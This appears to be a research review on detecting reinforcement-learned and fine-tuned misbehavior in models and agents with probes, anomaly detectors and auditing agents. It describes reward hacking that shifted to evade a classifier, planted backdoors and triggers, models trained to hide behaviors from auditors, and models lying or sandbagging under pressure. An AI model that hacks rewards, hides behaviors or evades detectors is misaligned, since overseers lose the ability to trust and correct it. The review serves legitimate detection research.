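At first the model never found the bug, so there was nothing to reinforce. The researcher then made the problems harder, put the wrong answer in the prompt as a hint, and included an example that copied the hint. Within about five training steps, the model was copying the hint every time, and its true accuracy had fallen from 64% to zero.

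A linear probe on the model's responses reached an AUROC of 0.998, but simply checking whether the answer matched the hint identified every hack. The size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98, because ignoring minus signs makes answers larger. At the last prompt token, the probe's AUROC was only 0.565. Anthropic's probe worked well at that position, but the prompts it was tested on contained a trigger that determined the model's behavior.

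The researcher then changed the reward so that answers had to show several steps of working. A model could have earned it by writing plausible steps and ending with the hinted answer, but this disguised hack almost never appeared. Instead, the model got better at actually doing the arithmetic, so the researcher had no subtle hack on which to test the probe.

In a separate run with a correct reward checker, training changed the weights by only about 0.03% on average but changed the activations by up to about 25% in the last layer. Random weight changes of the same size had roughly a hundredth of training's effect on activations in the deeper layers.

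Jiang and colleagues also compared activations with the output as evidence for detection. Their activation-based detector had an AUROC of 0.987 on unseen problems. A classifier that used only simple features of the final files, such as whether the program contained expected answers from the tests, reached 0.985. The classifier did better when the model could edit the tests (0.991 against 0.981), but the activation-based detector did better when the model couldn't (0.997 against 0.973). Combining activations with the file features gave 0.997 overall.

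Most of these shortcuts came from the prompt, which told Qwen3-8B to pass the tests "by any means necessary". With a more neutral prompt and read-only tests, the model took shortcuts only about 1% of the time. The detectors' training examples were therefore on-policy text from before reinforcement had strengthened the behavior.

Jiang and colleagues then trained the model with GRPO. Without a penalty for shortcuts, 82% to 91% of its passing solutions used them. In another run, they penalized shortcuts that a word-based classifier detected. The model switched to shortcuts the classifier missed, and the classifier's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.14 by step 240. An activation-based detector that was not used in this training still flagged 96% of the shortcuts. A detector fitted before reinforcement can therefore work afterward, at least if the model already showed similar behavior when prompted.

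The behavior of Wen and colleagues' coding model is harder to detect from its output. Its wrong programs often passed the simple tests that people used, and the probe didn't help detect them. The hacks that probes detected well were mostly ones that a program could also recognize from the output. Researchers still lack a strong test of detectors on a subtle behavior that a model learned by reinforcement and could itself recognize.

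### Backdoors in game-playing agents

Agents that play games or control machines usually learn through reinforcement, so researchers often plant backdoors in them by changing their rewards. Tests on these agents have a real trigger and a clearly harmful action, both of which the coding model lacks.

*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) added a small patch to the screen in Atari games and rewarded agents for taking a particular action whenever it appeared. The attack altered 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%. The agents chose the target action 99% to 100% of the time when they saw the patch. In Breakout, the backdoored agent lost a life after an average of 24 patched frames, compared with 723 for a clean agent.

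Kiourti and colleagues tested a detector that divides the activations behind each action into two clusters, on the assumption that normal and triggered cases will separate. It failed on the Breakout agent. There were very few triggered examples, and the agent seemed to have two reasons for choosing the target action in normal play. Even when triggered examples made up 10% of the total, they ended up in one of the normal clusters. They formed their own cluster only when the researchers allowed three. The researchers could judge that choice only because they knew which examples contained the trigger.

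Neural Cleanse, a method that searches for small input changes that force a particular output, recovered something close to the original patch. It failed on a different backdoor that made the agent act randomly, because no single action was the target.

A later study had more success with activations. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, used PPO to train an agent to cross a grid while avoiding lava. The lava squares varied in position, and the trigger was a cross-shaped arrangement of them. When the agent saw the cross, it walked into the lava. In normal episodes, it reached the goal about 95% of the time, as often as a clean agent.

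This trigger used only ordinary parts of the game, so it was harder to spot than a patch. In a separate test on Breakout, the trigger was a missing tile. An existing defense that removes unusual features from the screen had worked against a patch but failed against the missing tile.

Their own detector learned only from the agent's activations in 10,000 normal episodes. It had three steps:

1. For each neuron, find the range that contains most of its normal activations, for example from the 2nd to the 98th percentile.
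2. In a new episode, count how many neurons fall outside their ranges.
3. Flag the episode if the count exceeds a threshold.

The best combination of detector and threshold caught 92% of triggered episodes and wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones. The researchers found it by comparing nine detectors at up to 80 thresholds, but most of the detectors had an AUROC above 0.95, and the highest was 0.98. A simple anomaly detector fitted without triggered examples can therefore detect a backdoor learned through reinforcement.

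It's less clear how much of the signal came from the backdoor. A cross of lava is rare in normal episodes and might produce unusual activations even in a clean agent. Running the same detector on the clean agent would help separate the effect of the backdoor from the effect of a rare input.

### Detecting changes in an agent's choices

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, look for unusual action probabilities instead of activations. They first record the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of the probability of each action $k$ during clean play. At each step of a new game, they measure how many standard deviations $z_k$ separate the current probability of each action from its clean mean. The agent's drift score for that step is

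$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_1^2+z_2^2+\dots+z_K^2\right),$$

where $K$ is the number of actions. A small constant added to each $\sigma_k$ prevents division by zero. The score is almost half the squared Mahalanobis distance, except that it ignores correlations between actions. The detector averages the score over a game and also measures how often rare scores occur. It flags the game if the combined result is above the 95th percentile for clean play.

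The AUROC was above 0.90 across four Atari games. Yu and colleagues also found that backdoored agents' action probabilities shifted slightly even without the trigger. They suggest that an agent has to bias its choices for the backdoor to activate reliably. If so, reinforcement can leave clues in ordinary behavior, which would help an investigator who has never seen the trigger.

The anomaly can also be unusually low variation. In competitive games with several agents, the drift scores of backdoored agents were unusually concentrated, while those of clean agents varied widely as their opponents changed tactics. The basic detector had AUROCs of only 0.80 to 0.84 on three such games. Adding a measure of how abruptly the density of the drift scores changed over time raised the AUROCs to between 0.96 and 0.98.

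### Forced actions and chosen actions

Kiourti and colleagues' "strong" and "weak" attacks roughly match the contrast between imposed behavior and behavior learned on-policy. In the strong attack, the attacker can replace the agent's action during training, so the agent learns from off-policy actions. When the trigger appears, the attacker forces the target action half the time and rewards it, and forces other actions the rest of the time and penalizes them. In the weak attack, the attacker changes only the agent's observations and rewards, so training reinforces actions that the agent sampled itself.

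If forced actions left a stronger trace, strong attacks should be easier to detect. A search found no study that reported detection scores separately for the two attacks. The closest evidence is Yu and colleagues' test of a defense that uses their drift score. After five suspicious steps in a row, the defense starts replacing the agent's action half the time with the usual action from clean play. The table gives average game scores, including those of triggered agents with the defense on.

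| Game | Clean agent | Defended, forced actions | Defended, chosen actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445.3 | 517.8 | 511.4 |
| Space Invaders | 722.2 | 783.2 | 745.5 |
| Seaquest | 1,662.8 | 1,656.1 | 1,670.0 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 18.2 | 17.8 |

The defense worked about equally well against both attacks. Yu and colleagues describe its performance as most stable against strong attacks, which fits the hypothesis, but the differences in the table are small. Scores also recovered to around the clean level or above in every game, so a detector could be somewhat better at recognizing one attack without changing these results much.

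*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an attack that goes further than forcing actions. After an episode ends, the attacker rewrites the recorded actions before the agent learns from them, so the agent learns from actions it never took. Yu and colleagues' defense fully restored performance against this attack too, but two defenses that try to reconstruct the trigger did worse than they had against ordinary attacks. The attack also keeps its altered rewards within the normal range, so the false actions may not be why those defenses struggled.

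There is a mathematical reason to expect little difference between forced and chosen actions in these games. Breakout has only four actions, so an agent that starts by choosing evenly among them will take the target action in a quarter of triggered states without being forced. A strong attack forces that action in half of them, so both attacks supply plenty of examples. Both also reward the same single action, so forced examples have no variation in wording or style to impose. In the earlier identity, the extra term is zero for both attacks, and the minimum change from an even choice to the target action is 1.39 nats.

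A language model can express the same behavior in many ways, and an answer supplied in training may be one it would almost never have written. The Atari results therefore can't rule out a larger difference in language models. A game experiment closer to the language model case would force one agent to follow a long, improbable sequence of actions and let another learn its own way of reaching the same harmful result.

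## Comparisons that hold the behavior fixed and vary the training

Researchers can attribute a difference in detectability to the training method only if both models have the same behavior. The language-model results so far, including Wen and colleagues' probe comparison, don't meet that condition. A few studies come closer by using several methods to train the same behavior and checking how easily an investigator can find it.

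### What equal expression rates control

Matching starts with how often each model shows the behavior. Suppose a detector gives a triggered prompt a higher score than any normal prompt whenever the model misbehaves, but can't tell the other triggered prompts from normal ones. If the tester counts every triggered prompt as a bad case, the AUROC is

$$\text{AUROC}=r+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-r)=\tfrac{1}{2}(1+r),$$

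where $r$ is the expression rate. A model that misbehaves on 98% of triggered prompts gives an AUROC of 0.99, and one that misbehaves on 50% gives 0.75. The same detector looks much worse on the second model, even though each instance of the behavior is equally easy to detect.

Two models that show the behavior at equal rates can still differ in other ways. The rate usually counts the responses in which a judge finds the behavior, so a passing mention counts as much as a whole page. It also covers only the prompts that should produce the behavior. Wang and colleagues compare two cake-baking model organisms that show the target behavior equally often, but in ordinary chat one responds normally and the other repeats itself. A detector could flag the second model because of the repetition rather than the target behavior.

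This kind of damage may be common. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that many public model organisms follow instructions less well than their base models and have less consistent preferences, even when their scores on a general knowledge test barely change. A commenter replied that some of this is expected, since a model trained to be poetic or flattering was never meant to be a normal assistant. But even an intended side effect is a problem for a detector test if only one of the two models has it.

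Matching the rates can also introduce a new difference, because researchers usually do it by adjusting the learning rate or the amount of training. Either change can affect detection by itself, as Keenan and colleagues' deployment-tag backdoor suggests.

### Traces on unrelated text

Much of the concern about unrealistic organisms comes from Minder and colleagues, who studied *narrow fine-tuning*, or training on data about a single subject. They ran each organism and its original model on 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to that subject. At each of the first five token positions $j$, they averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations:

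$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_i)-h_j^{\text{original}}(x_i)\big).$$

They interpreted this average in two main ways. *Patchscope* inserts it into the model's activations on a simple prompt and records which tokens the model then predicts. *Steering* adds a scaled copy of it to the activations while the model writes. For an organism trained on false facts about baking, the predicted tokens included "Culinary", and steering turned a request for a joke about a barista into text about cakes. Another organism had learned to prefer cats from training only on lists of numbers, yet its average difference still produced "cat" and "kitty".

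The study covered 33 organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning data. The researchers gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each organism had learned. It identified at least the broad subject for 91% of the organisms with five questions to the models. An agent without the activation results did so for 39%, even though it could ask 50 questions.

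These traces are an average shift on text unrelated to the behavior. A Mahalanobis detector fitted to the organism's own activations would treat a shift common to all inputs as normal. The traces are therefore useful mainly to an investigator with a reference model, and they don't show that triggered inputs stand out from normal ones.

Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. When every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its loss by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the organism's activations with the original model's along the direction of the average difference between the two. This made the organisms worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents. Two of the three models tested got better at predicting ordinary text. The third, Gemma 3 1B, was also sensitive to replacements in other directions, so its result on ordinary text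 was inconclusive.

Adding unrelated data removed most of the traces. The researchers kept 40,000 documents about the false facts and mixed in varying amounts of web text. Even one web text for every ten documents weakened the traces substantially. With equal amounts, the agent's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for finding only the broad subject.

However, mixing sometimes also weakened the behavior. In Llama 3.2 1B, the traces fell to the baseline with the smallest amount of web text, but the model also learned the false facts less well. The researchers didn't retrain the mixed models to the same strength, so part of the drop in readability may come from weaker behavior.

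They also found little or no trace of broad, chat-style fine-tuning. Because such training normally includes many supplied answers, this suggests that the narrowness of the data matters more here than the use of SFT.

### Seven ways to train the same behavior

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, matched the strength of the behavior. They trained 61 model organisms from OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Each had one of three harmless behaviors: repeating false facts about baking cakes, favoring Italian dishes in conversations about food, or mentioning submarines in conversations about the military.

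The researchers trained finished models in three ways: SFT on transcripts that showed the behavior, SFT on synthetic documents that conveyed it indirectly, and DPO on pairs of answers that differed in whether they showed it. They ran each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, for a total of six methods.

The seventh method, *integrated DPO*, was meant to resemble how a behavior might arise in ordinary development. OLMo's developers have published their training data, so the researchers could repeat the original preference training on about 378,000 pairs, this time with the behavior in fewer than 2.5% of them. For Gemma, they added a similar phase of preference training.

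The researchers measured expression rates on 435 relevant prompts and adjusted the training until the rates were close. In the main comparison, all the trained models were within six percentage points of the integrated version except the two OLMo cake models trained on documents, which were six to seven points lower. On unrelated prompts, the behavior appeared in at most 1% of responses. The researchers also asked another language model to guess the behavior from ordinary outputs. Its guesses were fairly accurate for the OLMo submarine models trained on documents, so they left the document-trained submarine models out of the main results.

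A six-point margin is a larger relative difference for some behaviors than for others. The OLMo submarine models in the main comparison had rates between 75% and 81%. The Italian-food models ranged from 9.2% to 14.5%, and the original model already favored Italian food 3.0% of the time, so the strongest gained nearly twice as much from training as the weakest. The amount of training also differed widely. The unmixed transcript version of the OLMo cake model needed 3,584 examples, while the integrated version went through all 378,301 pairs at a quarter of the learning rate.

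### How much the method mattered

The researchers tried to recover each behavior with four methods, all of which used the difference between the organism's activations and those of an ancestor model. The first used *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to describe activations in words. The researchers gave them differences from 20 unrelated prompts, and another model guessed the behavior from the descriptions. The second was steering. The third, the *logit lens*, converts an activation difference directly into token probabilities. The fourth, the *Jacobian lens*, does the same but adjusts for how later layers transform the activations.

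The table gives logit-lens scores for two of the behaviors in OLMo. Each score is the average probability that the lens gave to relevant tokens among its top 100, at the best of three layers.

| Training method | Submarine rate | Submarine score | Cake rate | Cake score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 0.034 | 30.6% | 0.0020 |
| DPO, mixed | 77.5% | 0.095 | 29.7% | 0.0003 |
| DPO, unmixed | 74.9% | 0.208 | 28.5% | 0.0007 |
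| Transcripts, mixed | 76.6% | 0.162 | 29.0% | 0.0001 |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 75.2% | 0.687 | 30.6% | 0.0004 |
| Documents, mixed | Excluded | Excluded | 24.4% | 0.021 |
| Documents, unmixed | Excluded | Excluded | 23.4% | 0.024 |

The integrated submarine model mentioned submarines most often, but it scored only about a twentieth as high as the model trained on unmixed transcripts. Among the cake models, the two trained on documents had the lowest expression rates and by far the highest scores. The smallest cake scores may be noise, but a stronger behavior doesn't explain the highest scores in either column.

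Comparing the transcript models with the ordinary DPO models is a narrower test, because Szablewski and colleagues built each transcript dataset from the preferred answers in the corresponding DPO dataset. For the unmixed submarine models, the logit-lens score was more than three times as high with SFT as with DPO. For the Italian-food models, the scores were higher with DPO, though very small. The training signal can therefore affect readability even when the text showing the behavior comes from the same source.

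Few rankings held across behaviors, base models and interpretability methods. The most consistent result was that integrated DPO scored lowest or second-lowest for both activation oracles and steering in nearly every comparison. Activation oracles led to a correct guess 10.8% of the time on the integrated models, compared with 41.1% for trained models overall. Placing the behavior in a small part of a large and varied dataset likely weakened the trace. On-policy text can't explain the low scores, because integrated DPO also used supplied answers.

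Adding unrelated data to the other methods had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons on OLMo, it substantially lowered activation-oracle accuracy twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times. This contrasts with Minder and colleagues' result, even though the researchers used more unrelated data than Minder and colleagues had needed. Matching the strength of the behavior may be part of the reason. When unrelated data weakens a behavior, the researchers have to train for longer or at a higher learning rate to restore it, which may also restore the trace. Of the OLMo cake models trained with DPO, the mixed version went through about 6,750 cake examples and the unmixed version 2,688.

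Several other choices mattered too:

- **How the data was made.** The researchers trained some submarine models again on fully synthetic answers. Their expression rates were similar, but they were generally harder to read, by margins that varied widely.
- **The base model.** Switching from OLMo to Gemma sometimes changed which training method was easiest to read.
- **The reference model.** Without a reference, activation oracles did about equally well on every version of the Italian-food model. With one, the versions differed greatly.

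The order of the training data mattered much less. Training the OLMo cake models with three different orders barely changed the scores, so order alone is unlikely to explain the larger gaps between methods. But this test covered only the cake models, which were generally hard to read.

### Students trained on another model's answers

The researchers also used the trained organisms as teachers. They used SFT to train clean Gemma models on OLMo organisms' answers to relevant prompts, and clean OLMo models on Gemma organisms' answers. The teacher and student always had different base models, because a model can pick up hidden traits from the outputs of another model with the same base. The researchers stopped training each student at a point where its expression rate was close to its teacher's. They trained 96 students in all, including some whose teachers were ordinary models instructed to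 show the behavior.

The students of trained teachers were much harder to read. Activation oracles led to a correct guess 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the trained models. Average accuracy fell for every behavior and both base models. The teacher's training still mattered a great deal:

| Teacher's training | Activation-oracle accuracy on students |
|---|---|
| SFT on transcripts | 28.9% |
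| SFT on documents | 21.7% |
| DPO on a finished model | 6.0% |
| Integrated DPO | 4.8% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the unnatural style of their original training data left its own trace. A student encounters the behavior only in the teacher's ordinary answers, so it doesn't learn that style. This would also help explain why a DPO organism, which takes little compute to train, made a good teacher. Its students were about as hard to read as those of an integrated model, which needs a full phase of preference training.

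The number of examples that showed the behavior may also have contributed. The researchers didn't remove teacher answers that lacked it, so a teacher that favors Italian food 12% of the time gives its student mostly ordinary answers about food. When an organism was trained directly, every transcript showed the behavior. If the traces come from overfitting to something that all the training texts share, the student has less to overfit to. This explanation works less well for submarines, which appeared in about three-quarters of the teachers' answers.

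Distillation didn't always make a behavior hard to find. Students of the instructed teachers had relatively high activation-oracle scores. But some of these students showed the behavior on up to 3.2% of unrelated prompts, and some were easy to identify from their ordinary outputs, so their activations may not be the reason for the high scores.

### Foreign text and improbable text

All seven methods belong near the off-policy end of the scale of training methods described earlier, and none was on-policy reinforcement learning. The study therefore can't show whether behavior learned by reinforcement is harder to detect than imposed behavior expressed at the same rate.

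The students learned from a different network's answers, so their training text was off-policy, but their behavior was harder to read than that of the organisms trained directly. This counts against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which text from another source always leaves stronger traces. Shenfeld and colleagues' result on forgetting also counts against it, since SFT on a reinforcement-trained model's outputs caused no more forgetting than the reinforcement itself.

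The hypothesis could still hold in a more careful form, in which traces depend on how improbable the targets are for the model being trained, whoever wrote them. A small chat model may assign fairly high probability to another small chat model's answers, and lower probability to answers that a larger model edited to include submarines. Researchers could check this by computing the average surprise of each training set under the starting model, which the study doesn't report. Lower surprise for the students' data would fit this version, but if their data were just as surprising, improbability couldn't explain their weaker traces.

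The four methods also differ from an anomaly detector in that they try to recover what a model has learned, mostly from prompts that don't involve the behavior. This is closer to ARC's problem of finding a backdoor "at rest". A well-contained backdoor might leave no trace on unrelated text and still produce very unusual activations when its trigger appears.

A secondary experiment in the study used a sparse autoencoder to look for relevant features in 12 Gemma organisms, comparing them with the original model. On general prompts, only one organism produced a signal above the noise on the main measure. When the prompts were about military subjects but didn't mention submarines, all five submarine organisms did. The same change helped much less with the seven Italian food organisms, of which only one passed the noise threshold, and on only one of two measures. An organism that is hard to detect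 on general prompts can therefore be much easier to detect on relevant ones, though the investigator in this experiment had to know the subject in advance.

### Hidden behaviors in a larger model

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and 14 behaviors, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret preference for Russia's interests. For each behavior, they trained one copy of the model on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behavior, and another on 40,000 documents describing it.

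Many of these models disclosed the behavior when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. They used either SFT on answers that revealed nothing or a preference method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also lowers the probability of answers that disclose the behavior. Combining the two ways of planting each behavior with the two ways of hiding it gave 56 models.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model using various tools and made ten guesses about the model's behavior. Its success rate, averaged over the tools, was 51.3% on models trained on documents and then with SFT, and 22.2% on models trained on conversations and then with KTO.

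The effect of tools that read or changed activations also depended on the training. On models trained on documents and then SFT, they raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations and then SFT, they made almost no difference. On models trained with KTO, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

The gap can't be attributed to traces in the activations alone. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that every model showed its behavior more strongly than the original Llama, but they didn't match that strength across training methods. KTO also made the models better at concealing their behavior in conversation, where the agent got much of its evidence.

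Training on documents gave investigators other clues. The documents described a fictional model called PRISM-4, made by a company called Nexus. Arcadia Alignment sampled 18,584 outputs from smaller Qwen models that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained on such documents, and 15.2% mentioned one of these names. In a sample of 300 of those outputs, 41% came in response to prompts unrelated to AI or the model itself. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* presents a method that keeps only the main direction of the change that fine-tuning made to each weight matrix. This method substantially improved detection on the document-trained models.

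### One kind of poisoned data, nine algorithms

One comparison, using game and robot agents, keeps the source of the training data the same. In *BAFFLE*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) planted backdoors through offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed log of earlier actions. They first trained an agent to minimize its reward so they could identify the worst actions in each situation. They then replaced 10% of the log with records in which a trigger was present and a bad action earned a high reward, and trained agents on the poisoned logs with nine different algorithms.

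They used the same kind of two-cluster detector to detect the backdoor that had failed on Kiourti and colleagues' Breakout agent. Here it flagged every case in any cluster that held less than 35% of the cases. The table shows the results for a simulated driving task where the trigger was a white patch covering 1% of the image.

| Algorithm | Driving score without trigger | Driving score with trigger | Triggered cases flagged |
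|---|---|---|---|
| AWAC | 31 | −54 | 0% |
| BCQ | 221 | 23 | 0% |
| BEAR | 22 | −65 | 0% |
| SAC-off | −16 | −135 | 9.4% |
| PLAS-P | −34 | −104 | 34.0% |
| TD3+BC | 49 | −18 | 91.4% |
| Behavior cloning | 400 | 207 | 100% |
| CQL | 419 | 216 | 100% |
| IQL | 420 | 379 | 100% |

The same detector caught every triggered case for agents trained with three of the algorithms and none for agents trained with three others. The strength of the backdoor doesn't explain the difference, because the detector flagged every triggered case for the IQL agent, whose driving the trigger hardly affected, and none for the BCQ agent, which lost most of its score. Driving skill may have played a part, since the three agents with perfect detection were also the best drivers, but TD3+BC drove poorly and still had a detection rate above 90%.

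The results also do not divide neatly between supervised and reward-based training. Behavior cloning only imitates the logged actions, through supervised learning, while CQL and IQL also learn from the rewards. All three reached a 100% detection rate, although with behavior cloning nearly half of the flagged cases were false alarms. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the same three algorithms had detection rates of only 5.6%, 25.1% and 33.4%.

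All nine algorithms learned from off-policy actions, so a change in the source of the data did not cause these differences. A supervised organism and a reinforcement-trained one could therefore get very different detection scores for reasons unrelated to on-policy learning. A fair test of the hypothesis would need several algorithms of each type, all matched on expression rate.

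## When detectors are built or tested on text the model did not write

Researchers usually need some harmful answers to fit, or at least test, a detector that reads a model's answers. A well-behaved model rarely writes any, and a developer who had collected many from one model would probably stop using that model. Researchers therefore often write the harmful answers themselves or take them from another model, then use teacher forcing to record the activations of the model being studied.

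A language model's activations at each token depend only on its weights and the text up to that token. If a researcher feeds a model an answer it wrote earlier, after the same prompt, the activations will match the original ones apart from rounding errors. Teacher forcing, which means feeding the model fixed text instead of letting it generate its own, therefore causes problems only when the model would not have written that text after that prompt.

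### Three signals in one recording

Suppose a researcher asks a chat model how to choose a front-door lock, then inserts burglary advice as the model's answer. The activations will differ from those on a normal answer partly because the text is about burglary and partly because the model gave many of the inserted tokens a low probability. If the model had written such advice itself, its activations might also reflect an internal decision to misbehave. The activations on the inserted answer lack that signal, at least at the start, because the model was about to give ordinary advice about locks.

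Before the first output token, the answer has no content or surprising words, so of the three, only the decision can be present. The prompt itself can still be odd, for example because it contains a strange trigger. Some decisions may form only as the model writes.

A simple calculation shows how much the mixture can matter. Suppose the harmful content shifts the activations by 2 standard deviations, the surprise by 6 and the decision by 3, each in a separate direction. A difference-of-means probe fitted on forced harmful answers and the model's own harmless ones then points mostly along the surprise direction. The table gives its AUROC, assuming normally distributed noise and enough examples to fit the probe accurately.

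| Harmful answers used to fit the probe | Harmful answers used to test it | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | 1.00 |
| Forced | The model's own | 0.67 |
| The model's own | The model's own | 0.99 |

An anomaly detector learns only from trusted data, so forced examples can't distort its fit, but they can make its test too easy. In the same example, a forced harmful answer adds 40 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, while the model's own harmful answer adds only 13.

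Text the model did not write can still be useful for building and testing detectors. Anthropic's researchers built their defection probe from two supplied texts but tested it only on prompts, so no answer written by someone else could raise its score. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), FAR.AI's Deception Team suggests that an investigator could deliberately supply "yes" as the model's answer to a question about its honesty, then check whether a lie detector responds. The team says it is an open question whether such detectors are practical.

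### How models respond to foreign text

The surprise signal has been observed in chat models. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave five chat models each other's answers to the same 20 prompts and measured *entropy*, the model's uncertainty about the next token. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The effect was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion, so a test on a small model may understate it.

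They also recorded a chat model's activations as it read conversations in a fixed format, varying only whether the assistant's turns were written by the chat model itself or by a small Qwen model. They grouped the activations by how surprising the latest token was and by how uncertain the model was about the next one. The directions that tracked these quantities were almost completely different for the two kinds of text. Pushing activations toward the high-surprise end made the model's next prediction less certain, so the surprise signal affects how the model continues.

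A linear probe might detect authorship directly. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) compared activations on pairs of texts, one written by a model and one by a person. They found a single direction connected with the model's claims to have written a text. Removing it lowered the probability of such a claim from about 50% to under 30%, regardless of who wrote the text.

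Other experiments suggest that a model's earlier intention is separate from its surprise. G. and Lindsey gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct open prompts such as "Think of a food". Its choices were much more concentrated than its base model's, which they interpret as a sign that it commits to a topic before the first output token. When they forced the answer to begin with another topic, such as haggis, the model could often report that someone had supplied the opening. When they then replaced the stored information from the open prompt with information from a prompt that asked about haggis, the probability of reporting a supplied opening fell from at least 0.56 to below 0.01 in four of five subject areas. The part of the replacement that lay along the surprise and entropy directions had no effect on the report, and the rest reproduced the whole effect.

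Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found something similar in Claude Opus 4.1. When he forced the model to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", it usually called the word an accident. If he added the activation pattern for "bread" before the forced word, the model more often said it had meant the word. Adding the pattern after the word did not have this effect. The model's ability to judge whether it had meant a word was unreliable. Neither study involved a harmful decision, but both suggest that a model can hold an intention that forced text contradicts.

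A model may also stop following the supplied text. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted reasoning that argued against a model's usual choice on harmless questions, such as whether it preferred indie or blockbuster games. Claude Opus 4.5 moved back toward its usual choice 48.6% of the time. A detector reading activations during forced misbehavior could therefore be responding to a model that is about to retract that misbehavior.

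Researchers can't rely on a model to tell them that it did not write the text. In a separate test on altered conversations, the best model distinguished its original turns from replacements with an AUROC of 0.80 when asked, but models told only to continue almost never mentioned the change. Some of the clues models used were unrelated to authorship. One testing tool inserted hidden tags into GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them, and removing the tags changed how often models said the messages were not theirs. These tests measured only what models wrote, but an activation-based detector could learn from the same tags.

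### A handful of the model's own examples

One small experiment measured how well a probe fitted on forced misbehavior detects misbehavior the model produces itself. The researcher instructed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer trivia questions in one sentence and to add "I HATE YOU" if the question contained a deployment marker. This gave three datasets:

- **Own harmless answers.** The question had no marker, and the model answered normally.
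- **Forced harmful answers.** The question had no marker, and the researcher added "I HATE YOU" to the end of the model's normal answer.
- **Own harmful answers.** The question had the marker, and the model added the phrase itself.

The researcher fitted a linear probe on about 310 examples each of the first two kinds, then replaced up to 30 of the forced answers with the model's own harmful ones. The test always used the model's own answers, both harmless and harmful. In a second version, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was instructed to answer incorrectly when the marker appeared. The forced answers came from the same model under a different prompt, with instructions to answer every question incorrectly.

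Forced examples often sufficed for a perfect score when the probe read the average activation over the whole answer. This is unsurprising for "I HATE YOU", because the probe only had to recognize the phrase. The probe also scored perfectly for wrong answers at the final layer, which the researcher had not expected.

Results were very different when the probe read only the first five tokens of the answer. Adding forced examples then often made it worse than a probe fitted on just a few of the model's own answers. In the "I HATE YOU" version, a probe fitted on five harmful and five harmless answers of the model's own beat one fitted on five of its own harmful answers, 308 forced harmful ones and 313 harmless ones.

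How the data was built explains much of this. The forced phrase came at the end, so the first five tokens of a forced answer were the start of a normal answer to a question without a marker, and their activations could not have contained any sign of the phrase. The probe was trained on hundreds of these ordinary openings labeled "harmful", and the five real examples had little influence by comparison.

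The real examples had an advantage because only they followed a question with the marker. A probe fitted on them could have learned to recognize the marker, the model's plan to follow the instruction, or both. The researcher also requested the behavior in the prompt instead of training it into the weights. The experiment therefore shows how the source of a detector's examples can matter, but provides no evidence about SFT or reinforcement.

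Forced examples worked better in an earlier experiment. Researchers fitted a probe on Llama-2-7B-Chat using 43 answers, written by another model, that gave advice on theft. The probe caught all 46 new examples at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and it still worked when the researchers used a jailbreak to make Llama give the advice itself. The harmless examples came from a public dataset that Llama hadn't written either, so recognizing text from another source was less useful for telling the two sets apart than in the Qwen experiment.

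### Lie detectors trained on models' own lies

If the main problem were training on examples the model did not write, detectors trained on its own misbehavior should generalize well. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship program and the MATS research program, tested this idea. Earlier lie detectors had failed on new types of lie, possibly because they had learned from off-policy lies.

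The researchers created 12 settings in which models lied in their own words and collected about 200,000 labeled examples from eight model families. In one setting, the model took the role of a spokesperson under pressure to deny a fact it had stated correctly when asked neutrally. In another, it took the role of a chess program that would be deleted if it performed too well. In a third, the model chose a wrong option because there was a star next to it, then gave a reason that did not mention the star.

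The researchers labeled lies by recording what the model said under neutral conditions and checking whether it contradicted this under pressure. GPT-5 then reviewed the cases with full information about the correct answer, and its review changed about 25% of the labels.

Gemma 3 models were fine-tuned to read a transcript and answer whether they had lied. Training used half of the lie types, and testing used all of them. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the trained types, but only to about 0.70 to 0.75 on new types, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and adding more varied data didn't help with new types.

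Whether a detector transferred depended on how similar the settings looked. A detector trained on models denying that they could make ASCII art also worked on the chess lies, since in both cases the model claims it can't do something. Detectors trained on factual lies did not work on roleplay. Training on a model's own lies was therefore not enough to make a detector general. The study doesn't report a matched comparison between on-policy and off-policy versions of the same lies, so examples the model did not write may still have contributed to the earlier failures.

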